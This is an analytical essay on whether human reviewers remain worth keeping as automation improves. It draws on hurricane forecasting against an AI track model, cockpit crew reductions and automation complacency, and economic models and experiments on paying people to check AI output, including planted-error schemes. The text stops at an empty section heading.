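Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and wind strength of each tropical storm or hurricane at eight times over the next five days. Its specialists start from "guidance", the output of many computer models. Some models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, some rely on how past storms behaved, and since 2025 some have been AI models. Others, called consensus models, combine the output of several models. They either take a plain average or give more weight to models with a good record and correct for known biases. The specialists decide which models to trust, blend them, and publish the official forecast three hours after the time of the data it starts from. Slow models miss that deadline, so the specialists use those models' previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

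After each season, the Hurricane Center compares its forecasts with a reconstruction of what each storm did. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the actual one, and the intensity error is the difference in wind speed. Some storms are harder to predict than others, so the Center also calculates skill:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline is a simple model that uses the movement of past storms and of the current one, but no data on the current weather. *Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official two-day forecast in the Atlantic in 2025 missed by 53 nautical miles on average (about 100 km) and had a skill of 72%, so the baseline must have missed by about 190 nautical miles.

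Over roughly two decades, errors in official track forecasts one to three days ahead fell by about 75%. *Forecast Verification Report, 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) reports that official forecasts in 2024 set accuracy records at every forecast period in the Atlantic. Better models probably account for most of this improvement. The specialists' contribution is the difference in accuracy between the official forecast and the guidance they had. For Atlantic tracks in 2023–25, they added almost nothing to a good consensus model, but they beat the best single conventional model by about 5% in skill.

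### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

Google DeepMind's AI model changed how the official forecasts compare with single models. It learned from historical records and contains no physical equations. In September 2026 the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* that its five-day track forecasts were beating the official ones by as much as 30%. That would be up to about 50 nautical miles, based on the 2025 Atlantic average five-day error of 162 nautical miles. The last row below comes from Lowry's article and the others from Cangialosi and colleagues.

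| Seasons | Official track forecasts | Official intensity forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2023–25 | Level with the best consensus models | Level with the best consensus models or better |
| Atlantic, 2025 | Better than the consensus models; slightly worse than DeepMind up to three days ahead | Best at 12 hours and four days; otherwise level with DeepMind |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | Better than the consensus models from two days ahead, but worse than DeepMind | Level with the best consensus models |
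| Atlantic and Pacific, 2026 to September 6 | Worse than DeepMind, by up to 30% at five days | Level with DeepMind; worse than one consensus model |

This kind of comparison is usually a little unfair to the forecasters, because it is easier to pick the best model after the season than before it. That objection is weaker now that the same model has produced the best track forecasts two years in a row. The specialists also had access to DeepMind's forecasts and could have matched their accuracy by copying them. The gap is therefore the average track error that the specialists added by departing from those forecasts.

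Lowry explains that forecasters knowingly accept some of that loss of accuracy to keep the official track steady. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every six hours, but officials can't order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it in the afternoon. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually until they are sure that a shift is real. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the lowest average track error, but its forecasts jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

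Steadiness is a real advantage that average error doesn't measure. But it may not require a person, because a simple program could also smooth DeepMind's forecasts from one run to the next. A fair test would compare the official forecasts with those smoothed forecasts.

### What the forecasters are for

Dan Brown, the Hurricane Center's operations chief, argues that specialists are still needed in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. He says models can "wildly flip" between runs, so someone with experience has to judge which of them best capture a given storm. He adds that an algorithm doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure, and concludes that the specialist "becomes more important than ever".

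Brown is defending the people he works with, and the evidence for his claim is mixed. Choosing among models helps less when one model is usually best. People also don't always have an advantage in difficult storms. Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was difficult because steering winds were weak and the models disagreed widely. According to slides from NOAA, the Hurricane Center's parent agency, the official track forecast was better than nearly every model's, but DeepMind's was comparable or slightly better.

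The best evidence that specialists improve forecasts comes from rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (35 mph) in a day. About 10% of Atlantic forecasts in 2025 involved such episodes. They are dangerous because people who prepared for a weak storm may have no time to leave. Cangialosi and colleagues found that in 2023–25 official forecasts predicted a larger share of these episodes than the models did, in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. But the Center had not begun using AI models in the first two of those seasons, so this lead may not last.

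Specialists also issue the warnings. The Hurricane Center puts out a watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds or storm surge on a coast, and a warning about 36 hours before. Besides forecasting, someone must decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing a disaster. The Center is accountable for the results. It publishes its forecast errors back to 1970, and under a federal performance law it reports them against annual targets. In 2025 it narrowly missed its Atlantic track target, with an error of 53.4 nautical miles against a goal of 52, and missed the intensity target by more.

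The Hurricane Center is a public agency and doesn't need its forecasters to make a profit, so its record is a test of the premise that organisations keep reviewers mainly because reviewers pay for themselves. It kept its specialists when their track forecasts were only as accurate as a consensus model's, and it has kept them since DeepMind's became more accurate than theirs. Accountability and control seem to be part of the reason.

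But the specialists may still pay for themselves if we count society's losses. Their salaries are small next to the cost of evacuating a long stretch of coast, so steadier forecasts or one more correctly predicted burst of strengthening could save enough to cover them for years. If so, the premise still holds in a broader form, in which reviewers stay because their work is worth its cost to the public, even if it doesn't save the agency money.

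A firm in the same position would have less reason to wait. Much of the loss from a bad forecast would fall on other people, and its competitors might already have cut the job. The firm might not know that its staff had fallen behind, since few firms score every human decision against the machine's and publish the result. The Hurricane Center only began using AI models in June 2025, and two seasons is not long for a government agency to reorganise around a new tool, so its specialists could still lose the job of forecasting storm tracks and keep the job of issuing warnings.

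## Airline cockpits: attention, lost skill and smaller crews

Hurricane specialists stay in practice by making a new forecast every six hours, but airline pilots on a long flight may have nothing to correct for hours, because the autopilot holds the plane's course, height and speed. Much of the early research on whether people stay attentive and skilled while a machine does the work is therefore about cockpits. Airlines have already removed the flight engineer from the cockpit, and manufacturers would like one pilot to fly alone for part of the trip.

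### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of the problem. It is mainly about industrial plants but takes some examples from flight decks. Designers automate a process partly because they think its human operators are unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operators are left with the rest, which is usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

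Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth moves, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine do this may be a novice again. But when a person has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also feared that the first automated plants depended on people who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would never learn. Doctors who work with AI may lose skill in a similar way.

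An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Watching an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Experiments had already shown that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check each step, only whether the result looks acceptable.

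Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process themselves briefly each shift, or giving them practice in a simulator. A system can shut itself down where stopping is cheap and safe, but a plane in the air can't. The "final irony" is that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get almost no practice on the job. In the break-even rule, this means the cost of a capable reviewer (c) can rise as the error rate (p) falls. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

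### Complacency in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated plane on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel themselves while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed.

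For some participants, the system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently with either system.

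This suggests that people neglect a steady system when they have something else to do, which is often sensible. The researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that even a person who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove complacency, an experimenter must show that the person checked less often than the risk justified. Their objection concerns whether to blame the operator, but an employer still has a reviewer who misses errors.

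In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises mainly when several tasks compete for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. They reached similar conclusions about automation bias, which they found in teams as well as individuals.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how much an automated aid reduces people's attention. Eighty students kept a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that alerted them when a gauge or the map required a response, but it failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events and students without it missed 0.18, so the detection rates were about 59% and 97%.

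The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Even so, the students did better with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 without it. But the aid itself was right on 88, so following it blindly would have worked about as well, which makes this augmentation with almost no complementarity. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, so they did not simply trust it too much. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors.

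### Does a second crew member help?

If one person misses 30% of a machine's errors, two people who watch independently should both miss only 9%. Skitka tested this with 144 students in 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number. If partners had watched independently, two-person crews would have missed only about 0.6 events, and an experiment of this size would probably have detected so large an improvement.

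However, the second person also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, meant to stand in for a co-pilot's other duties, and only the first person could press the response buttons. The participants were also students, although a companion NASA simulation found the same bias among professional pilots flying in pairs. That simulation had no solo pilots for comparison.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published the experiment in 2000, found that telling students they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with each one. Explaining automation bias to the students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it did not make them notice more of the events that the aid missed. It is apparently easier to train people to doubt an instruction in front of them than to look for problems when nothing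 prompts them to.

### From three people to two

Many early jet airliners carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots and managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems. As automation took over more of this work, manufacturers began to design planes for two pilots. Komons (1987) traces the argument over the third crew member from 1947 to 1981 in *The third man*, a history for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

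Airlines wanted smaller crews because they cost less. Two-pilot cockpits also let the same pilots fly Boeing's new 757 and 767, which made scheduling easier and training cheaper, according to FlightLogic's summary of an article in the trade publication Leeham News. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, argued that a third person provided extra "eyes, ears, and hands" if a pilot fell ill or the workload became heavy. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* states that the union's policy of supporting three-person crews was part of the reason Boeing's first 737s needed three people.

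United Airlines received its first 737 in 1968 and had to fly the type with three crew members until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, although Boeing had built the plane so that two could fly it. For 13 years the airline paid for a crew member it didn't want. This counts against the premise that organisations drop what isn't worth the money, or at least shows that a strong union can delay them as effectively as a law can.

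The dispute came to a head over the DC-9-80, which the FAA approved for two pilots in August 1980. President Reagan appointed a three-member panel in March 1981 under an agreement that averted a pilots' walkout. The panel, the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981), reviewed the FAA's decision and also considered the 757 and 767. It reported in July that the DC-9-80 was safe with two pilots, a finding that The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* called a blow to the union. Boeing then had to convert about 30 of its 767s from three-person to two-person cockpits, according to FlightLogic, which suggests that airlines wanted the savings quickly.

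The danger the unions predicted has not shown up in the safety record. Two-pilot planes replaced nearly all the older ones, and airline accident rates fell a long way over the same decades. ALPA now defends the two-pilot crew, and ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) describes commercial aviation as the safest way to travel. Removing the engineer may still have done some harm, but any harm was small enough to be hidden by improvements in engines, collision warnings and training over the same period.

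### Proposals for one pilot

Manufacturers have proposed two further reductions in crew size. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, and in single-pilot operations one pilot flies the whole trip. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German research centres to study both. They examined the cruise proposal most closely, using a literature review, a survey of pilots, interviews with manufacturers, and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

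The cruise proposal is meant to save money on long-haul flights, which now carry extra pilots so that crew members can take turns sleeping. But Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, expected little economic benefit. Airlines would have to pay for new automation, procedures and training. They could save money if regulators also let pilots work longer hours, but the researchers found no sign of such a change. Using a single pilot for the whole flight would save more, since the airline would not pay a second pilot.

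Safety was the larger problem. EASA's standard was that a pilot flying alone during the cruise had to be as safe as a crew of two, and Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently show that this standard could be met. They looked for something that could do each of the resting pilot's jobs.

| Job | Possible replacement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the other pilot is ill or asleep | Cameras, eye trackers, visits by cabin crew | Sensors are less accurate than a colleague, and visits may come too late |
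| Checking the other pilot's decisions | Software, or pilots checking their own work | Software can't check every decision, and people miss their own mistakes |
| Taking over in an emergency | Waking the resting pilot | Grogginess can impair judgement for up to 35 minutes |
| Covering a toilet break | None | Solo periods last up to 150 minutes, and pilots go about every two hours |

In one simulator exercise, a pilot flying alone during a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to. The mistake became apparent only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. In another experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

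Not all the results favoured two pilots. After an interrupted solo period, crews handled an engine fire as well as crews that had been together throughout, though the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. European guidance already lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, so the comparison is between longer and shorter periods with one pilot flying alone. The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of their planned systems. The conclusion is that the case for one pilot remains unproven, which falls short of showing that flying with one is dangerous.

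### Why a second pilot can be worth the money

The EASA project found no adequate replacement for a second pilot, while in Skitka's study a second crew member seemed to add nothing. These results are compatible because some failures affect both crew members and others affect only one. Skitka's students were both supposed to catch mistakes by the same aid, and both could relax because they had it. But one pilot's heart attack doesn't make the other less alert, and if one pilot chooses the wrong airport, the other can question the choice. So a second pilot can be worth keeping even if neither pilot flies better than the autopilot.

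Removing the flight engineer hardly changed the risk that nobody on board could fly the plane, because two pilots remained, but removing one of those pilots could raise it greatly. Rutten and colleagues estimate that a pilot aged 55 to 65 has around a one-in-a-million chance of suddenly and completely losing the ability to fly. If we assume that this is the risk per flight hour and that pilots fall ill independently, an airline that flies a million hours a year with one pilot on each plane would expect one plane a year to have nobody able to fly it. With two pilots on each plane, it would expect one every million years. The real risk with two pilots is higher than this calculation suggests, because smoke or a loss of cabin pressure can disable both.

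If each such event would cause a crash costing $2 billion, a second pilot who can always take over prevents an expected loss of $2,000 per flight hour. A pilot might cost the airline $200 an hour, so protection against incapacity alone would be worth ten times the cost of the second pilot. These costs are only examples, but the conclusion would still hold if they changed a lot.

If an airliner could reliably land itself after its pilot collapsed, the risk of incapacity would no longer justify a second pilot on its own. Some small planes already have an emergency system that does this. If a similar system on an airliner worked 95% of the time, the expected loss from incapacity would fall to $100 per hour. The rest of the case for a second pilot would depend on the benefit of pilots checking each other, which is harder to measure. ALPA, a pilots' union, cites research in which two-pilot crews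 kept to the flight path better than smaller crews did, but the union has an obvious interest in keeping two pilots.

Trials in service can't easily settle the question either. A second pilot who costs $200 an hour covers that cost by preventing one $2 billion crash every ten million flight hours. Showing with 95% confidence that single-pilot flying causes extra crashes less often than that would take about 30 million single-pilot hours with no such crash.

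### How aviation keeps the second pilot useful

European rules require two pilots on airline flights with jets or with planes that have more than nine passenger seats, and allow one pilot only on certain turboprops. Anyone who wants to remove a pilot must first satisfy the regulator that the change is safe, so uncertainty about rare accidents helps to keep the second pilot in the cockpit. Utah's trial program for prescriptions instead fixed in advance how many reviews would come before the next reduction in human oversight.

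A legal requirement alone could produce two bored people who check nothing. Airlines therefore train pilots to watch each other for subtle signs of illness, such as confused actions or a change in skin colour. In an older simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacity. Crews also return regularly to simulators to practise handling failures they may never meet in the air. Bainbridge recommended this practice but warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should also teach general ways of solving problems.

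Accident investigations show where that training falls short. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots put the plane into a stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half later, but the crew never recovered from the stall, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators recommended that pilots regularly practice flying manually and recovering from stalls, including at high altitude. The crash is strong evidence for Bainbridge's point about lost skill. It also shows that a second or even a third pilot may not help when none of them understands what the plane is doing.

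Investigators mostly study flights that went wrong, so their work provides little evidence of how often pilots prevent accidents. Airlines also collect voluntary reports from their crews. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a NASA and FAA study that drew on such reports and compared two-pilot, reduced and single-pilot crews. The study aimed to "quantify the human pilot contribution", both to support two-pilot crews and to find out what automation would need to do to replace a pilot.

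### Where things stand in late 2026

EASA has paused its work on single-pilot airline flights. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reported that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, EASA does not foresee such flights in the next decade. Airbus responded that it expects to need "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command", wording that would still allow a single pilot.

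Unions are campaigning against smaller crews. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation calls them "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and warns that automation will next threaten cabin and ground staff. The campaign is about jobs as well as safety, as it was in 1981. That doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but it is a reason to rely more on the simulator studies than on the unions' account of them.

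Fatigue can be used to argue both for and against smaller crews. In October, Daleo (2026) reported in *Survey* that more than three-quarters of some 7,200 pilots surveyed by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, had experienced "microsleeps". If a pilot dozes off while alone in the cockpit, nobody is there to notice. But the survey also suggests that two-pilot crews are less watchful than the rules assume. Planned sleep during the cruise might leave pilots more alert for landing, though Rutten and colleagues could not tell whether it would.

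In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew an exemption that for 40 years had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that otherwise require two. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the change affected about 1,250 aircraft. The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's rules, according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets*, from the German outlet aero.de (2026), also points to fatal accidents.

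These are older business jets, so they show little about whether a modern airliner could fly with one pilot. But they show that a regulator can reverse a reduction in crew, and that the safety of allowing pilots to fly alone depends on operators following the conditions. The reversal may not last. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by late October, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights. One option is a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design.

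## Paying a checker when the AI is almost always right

A reviewer of AI output is useful only if they check it, whereas a second pilot is useful even on a flight with nothing to correct, because the first pilot might collapse. An employer usually can't tell whether the reviewer checked, because ten minutes of careful reading and two seconds of scrolling both end in a click on "approve". The employer can pay the reviewer for correct results instead, but those results depend less on the reviewer as the AI improves.

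In 2025, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described what they called the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI becomes more reliable, the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply, according to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. A firm may then give up on human review even where a person and an AI together would do best. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version, called incentive collapse, in which pay tied to accuracy must grow without limit to keep a reviewer attentive as AI errors become rare.

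### Why the pay has to rise

The break-even rule treated the detection rate q as a fixed number. In the model of Yin and colleagues, the reviewer chooses it. The AI's output is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer decides how much effort e to spend on it, from 0 (copying the AI) to 1 (checking everything). Effort costs the reviewer c(e) in time and tedium, and the cost rises faster as effort increases. The detection rate q(e) also rises with effort, but with diminishing returns, and reaches 100% at full effort. An output ends up wrong only if the AI erred and the reviewer missed it, so it is correct with probability

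1 − p × (1 − q(e))

Suppose the firm pays a reward R for each correct output. If the AI is wrong with probability p, a reviewer who copies it still collects R with probability 1 − p. When p is 1%, perfect checking raises the chance of getting the reward only from 99% to 100%.

For example, suppose q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, in dollars. Half effort then catches half of the errors and costs the reviewer 12.5 cents. Effort adds R × p × e to the reviewer's expected pay, and the reviewer does best by choosing e = R × p. To hold effort at 0.5, the firm must set R at 0.5 / p.

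| AI error rate (p) | Reward per correct output (R) | Expected pay at effort 0.5 | Expected pay for copying the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $4.50 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $49.50 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $499.50 |

In every row, the reviewer earns an extra 25 cents for making an effort, and the rest of the pay is for work the AI did. The firm pays $95 per error caught in the first row and about $1 million in the last.

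Yin and colleagues prove that under any linear scheme, meaning one that pays a fixed amount per correct output, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. A reviewer keeps up a given level of effort only if the pay for a little more effort makes that effort worthwhile. A little more effort improves accuracy by an amount proportional to p, so the payment per correct output has to grow as p shrinks. Random spot checks don't help, because the AI is right on nearly all the outputs the firm checks.

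This proof assumes that pay can't be negative. If the firm could fine the reviewer $500 for each missed error, the incentive at p = 0.1% would be the same, and the expected fine at effort 0.5 would be only 25 cents per output. But few employees would accept such a contract, and many couldn't pay the fine.

A second theorem covers every scheme that pays more for more correct outputs, including bonuses for reaching a target. Expected pay under these schemes must still grow without limit as p approaches zero, but it may grow only as fast as the logarithm of 1/p if the reviewer is indifferent to risk. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

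However, the proof of the second theorem assumes that the firm keeps the same payment rule as the AI improves. A firm that changes the rule can get the same effort for much less money. Suppose that p is 0.1% and the firm pays $824 for a batch of 1,000 outputs, but only if no error gets through. The reviewer again does best by choosing an effort of 0.5, which gives a 61% chance of the bonus. Expected pay is then about 50 cents per output instead of $500. But the batches must get longer as errors get rarer. At an error rate of one in a million, a batch would be a million outputs, which might take longer than a reviewer's career to check. Someone would also have to find out whether any errors got through.

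### What a firm can do

Bastani and Cachon's work leaves a firm with three options: pay more, drop the reviewer, or choose a less reliable AI.

Paying more makes sense where an uncaught error is very expensive. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in a model of investment firms. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker slacks off, so the firm has to give the worker a larger share of the gains to keep them trying.

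Dropping the reviewer saves all of the reviewer's pay, and it becomes worthwhile sooner if the pay needed to keep a reviewer attentive keeps rising. A firm can also keep the reviewer but stop paying for careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models an AI that makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. In the model, firms then replace well-paid jobs that demand care with badly paid jobs that don't, sometimes even when careful work would create more value. If the job is reviewing AI output, a person still reviews it but may do little more than approve whatever the AI produces.

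A less reliable AI gives the reviewer more errors to find. Athey, Bryan and Gans had already argued in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a firm may invest less in an AI's reliability when it wants people to keep trying. But this works only if the reviewer becomes far more attentive. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer must catch 90% of its errors just to match an unreviewed AI that is wrong 1% of the time.

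The Wharton summary recommends a more practical design, an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the earlier example, the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time overall but 4% of the time on an identifiable tenth of its outputs. Holding effort at 0.5 on every output would take a reward of $100 each. On the weak tenth, which contains 80% of the errors, it would take $12.50. Selective automation therefore reduces both the number of reviews and the reward needed to keep checkers attentive.

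### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose using sentinel tasks to separate the reviewer's pay from the AI's error rate. In these tasks, which are a random share of the total, the firm makes the AI give a wrong answer and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting it. The reviewer knows how often this happens but not which outputs contain a planted error, so they have to treat every output as a possible bonus.

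If the firm plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays $10 for each one caught, the reviewer in the example chooses an effort of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The AI's own error rate doesn't appear in the calculation, so effort stays at 0.5 however good the AI becomes. The expected bonus is 0.05 × $10 × 0.5, or 25 cents per output. Effort earned the same amount in the table, but the firm no longer pays for answers the AI got right by itself.

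Planted errors make it affordable to keep a reviewer attentive, but they don't make real errors any more common. At p = 0.1%, about 98% of the wrong outputs the reviewer sees would be planted. The firm would pay about $530 in bonuses for each real error caught, compared with about $5 at p = 10%. A firm that loses $300 per error would therefore still drop the reviewer at p = 0.1%.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data and found that it cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70–80%. But they simulated the reviewers and assumed that all of them respond to pay in the same known way. Real reviewers would raise at least three further problems:

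- **Planted errors must resemble real ones.** A firm can easily change a figure in a correct report, but a reviewer who learns to spot changed figures may still miss a faulty argument.
- **Someone must know the right answer.** The firm can only plant errors in work that it can already check. If an AI does work that nobody at the firm can check, the firm can't plant the kind of error that it most needs people to catch.
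- **The bonus can reward false alarms.** If each question has only two possible answers, a reviewer can collect every bonus by always reversing the AI. The firm would have to penalise wrong corrections too.

The firm also has to remove any planted error that the reviewer misses. A fake overdose in a prescription must not reach the pharmacy.

### False guns in the luggage

Airports have planted errors for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns and other threats into X-ray images of real bags. Many countries now require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The idea of planting errors is older. Schwaninger and Wales quote a 1964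 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about similar suggestions for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

The system usually adds a fake threat to between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener presses the button to report a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether it planted one. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores. Seeing threats more often should also help screeners notice them.

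In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. So an employer can use planted errors to identify which reviewers are good at finding real ones.

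However, screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. This may be partly because planted images are easier. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the planted images to be unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, either because screeners improved or because they began to recognise the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average score approaches 90%.

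An employer also needs many planted errors to judge one person. About 100 images gave a rough ranking of screeners while the images were still hard enough, but decisions that affect someone's job require more. By the last six months, a highly reliable score would have taken 728 images per screener, more than any screener had seen. At a planting rate of 3%, a screener would have to check over 24,000 bags to see that many.

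This doesn't show how much planted threats improve attention, because every screener in the study saw them. Planted threats also don't prevent fatigue. The Swiss aviation-security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study in which screeners with a heavy workload caught 2% fewer planted threats after ten minutes, and detection then fell faster. Airports therefore rotate screeners between jobs, typically about every 20 minutes.

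Airport screening also suits the method unusually well because everyone agrees on what a gun looks like, and a computer can instantly add one to a picture of a bag. It takes an expert to write a false legal argument or put a subtle flaw in a medical summary, so these would be harder to produce in large numbers.

### Do reviewers behave as the theory predicts?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether each candidate's maths ability was above a threshold. The applications used data from an international skills survey, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI, and others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85%, or practically always. They knew which kind they had, practised with it first, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

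| AI's accuracy | Recruiters followed the AI | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent 38% less time on each application than those with the 75% accurate AI. This is close to the 40% reduction the theory predicts in the worked example, where effort is proportional to the error rate and the error rate falls from 25% to 15%.

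But the match is probably luck, because the other two groups don't fit. Recruiters without AI had nothing to copy and should have worked hardest, yet they spent only 20 seconds per application. Those with the near-perfect AI should have stopped checking, but they spent 19 seconds per application and overruled the AI 15% of the time, although the instructions had told them it was right more than 99% of the time. The weaker AI seems to have made recruiters more careful than usual, while better AI barely changed their effort.

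The effect on quality is also uncertain. The two groups with imperfect AI did not differ significantly in how many decisions they got right or in how many sections of each application they opened. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on a score that also took their confidence into account, and that difference was borderline significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the 85% accurate AI working alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten percentage points. A firm that wanted the most accurate decisions would have removed the recruiters instead of giving them a worse AI to keep them attentive. Collins also notes that the instructions described the better AI more favourably, so the wording might have changed people's behaviour more than the accuracy did. He doubts that the difference in quality would replicate, but is more confident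 in the difference in time.

Other studies support the idea that people check less when errors are less likely. In the fact-checking experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI agents, found that repeated success made checking seem less worthwhile. One participant had relaxed until the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

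That participant was judging the error rate from recent experience, whereas the reviewer in the contracting model knows it exactly. People who rely on experience get fewer reminders that the AI can fail as it improves. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show in a model that people who judge an AI's ability correctly get better results as it improves, but people who overrate it may cut their effort so much that a better AI makes the combined result worse. When people overrate the AI, telling them its true error rate would help. Planted errors might also help, even with no bonus attached, because they remind reviewers to look.

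There is less evidence that bonuses make checkers more attentive. Jain and colleagues offered their fact-checkers a bonus for correct ratings, but it did not significantly raise accuracy, with or without AI assistance, and it did not reduce over-reliance on the AI. The bonus may have been too small, or the raters may already have been doing their best. If they were already doing their best, an employer would gain more from better tools or training than from higher pay. These studies are all short experiments or interviews, and none follows paid reviewers through months of real work as their AI improves.

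### Pride, reputation and blame

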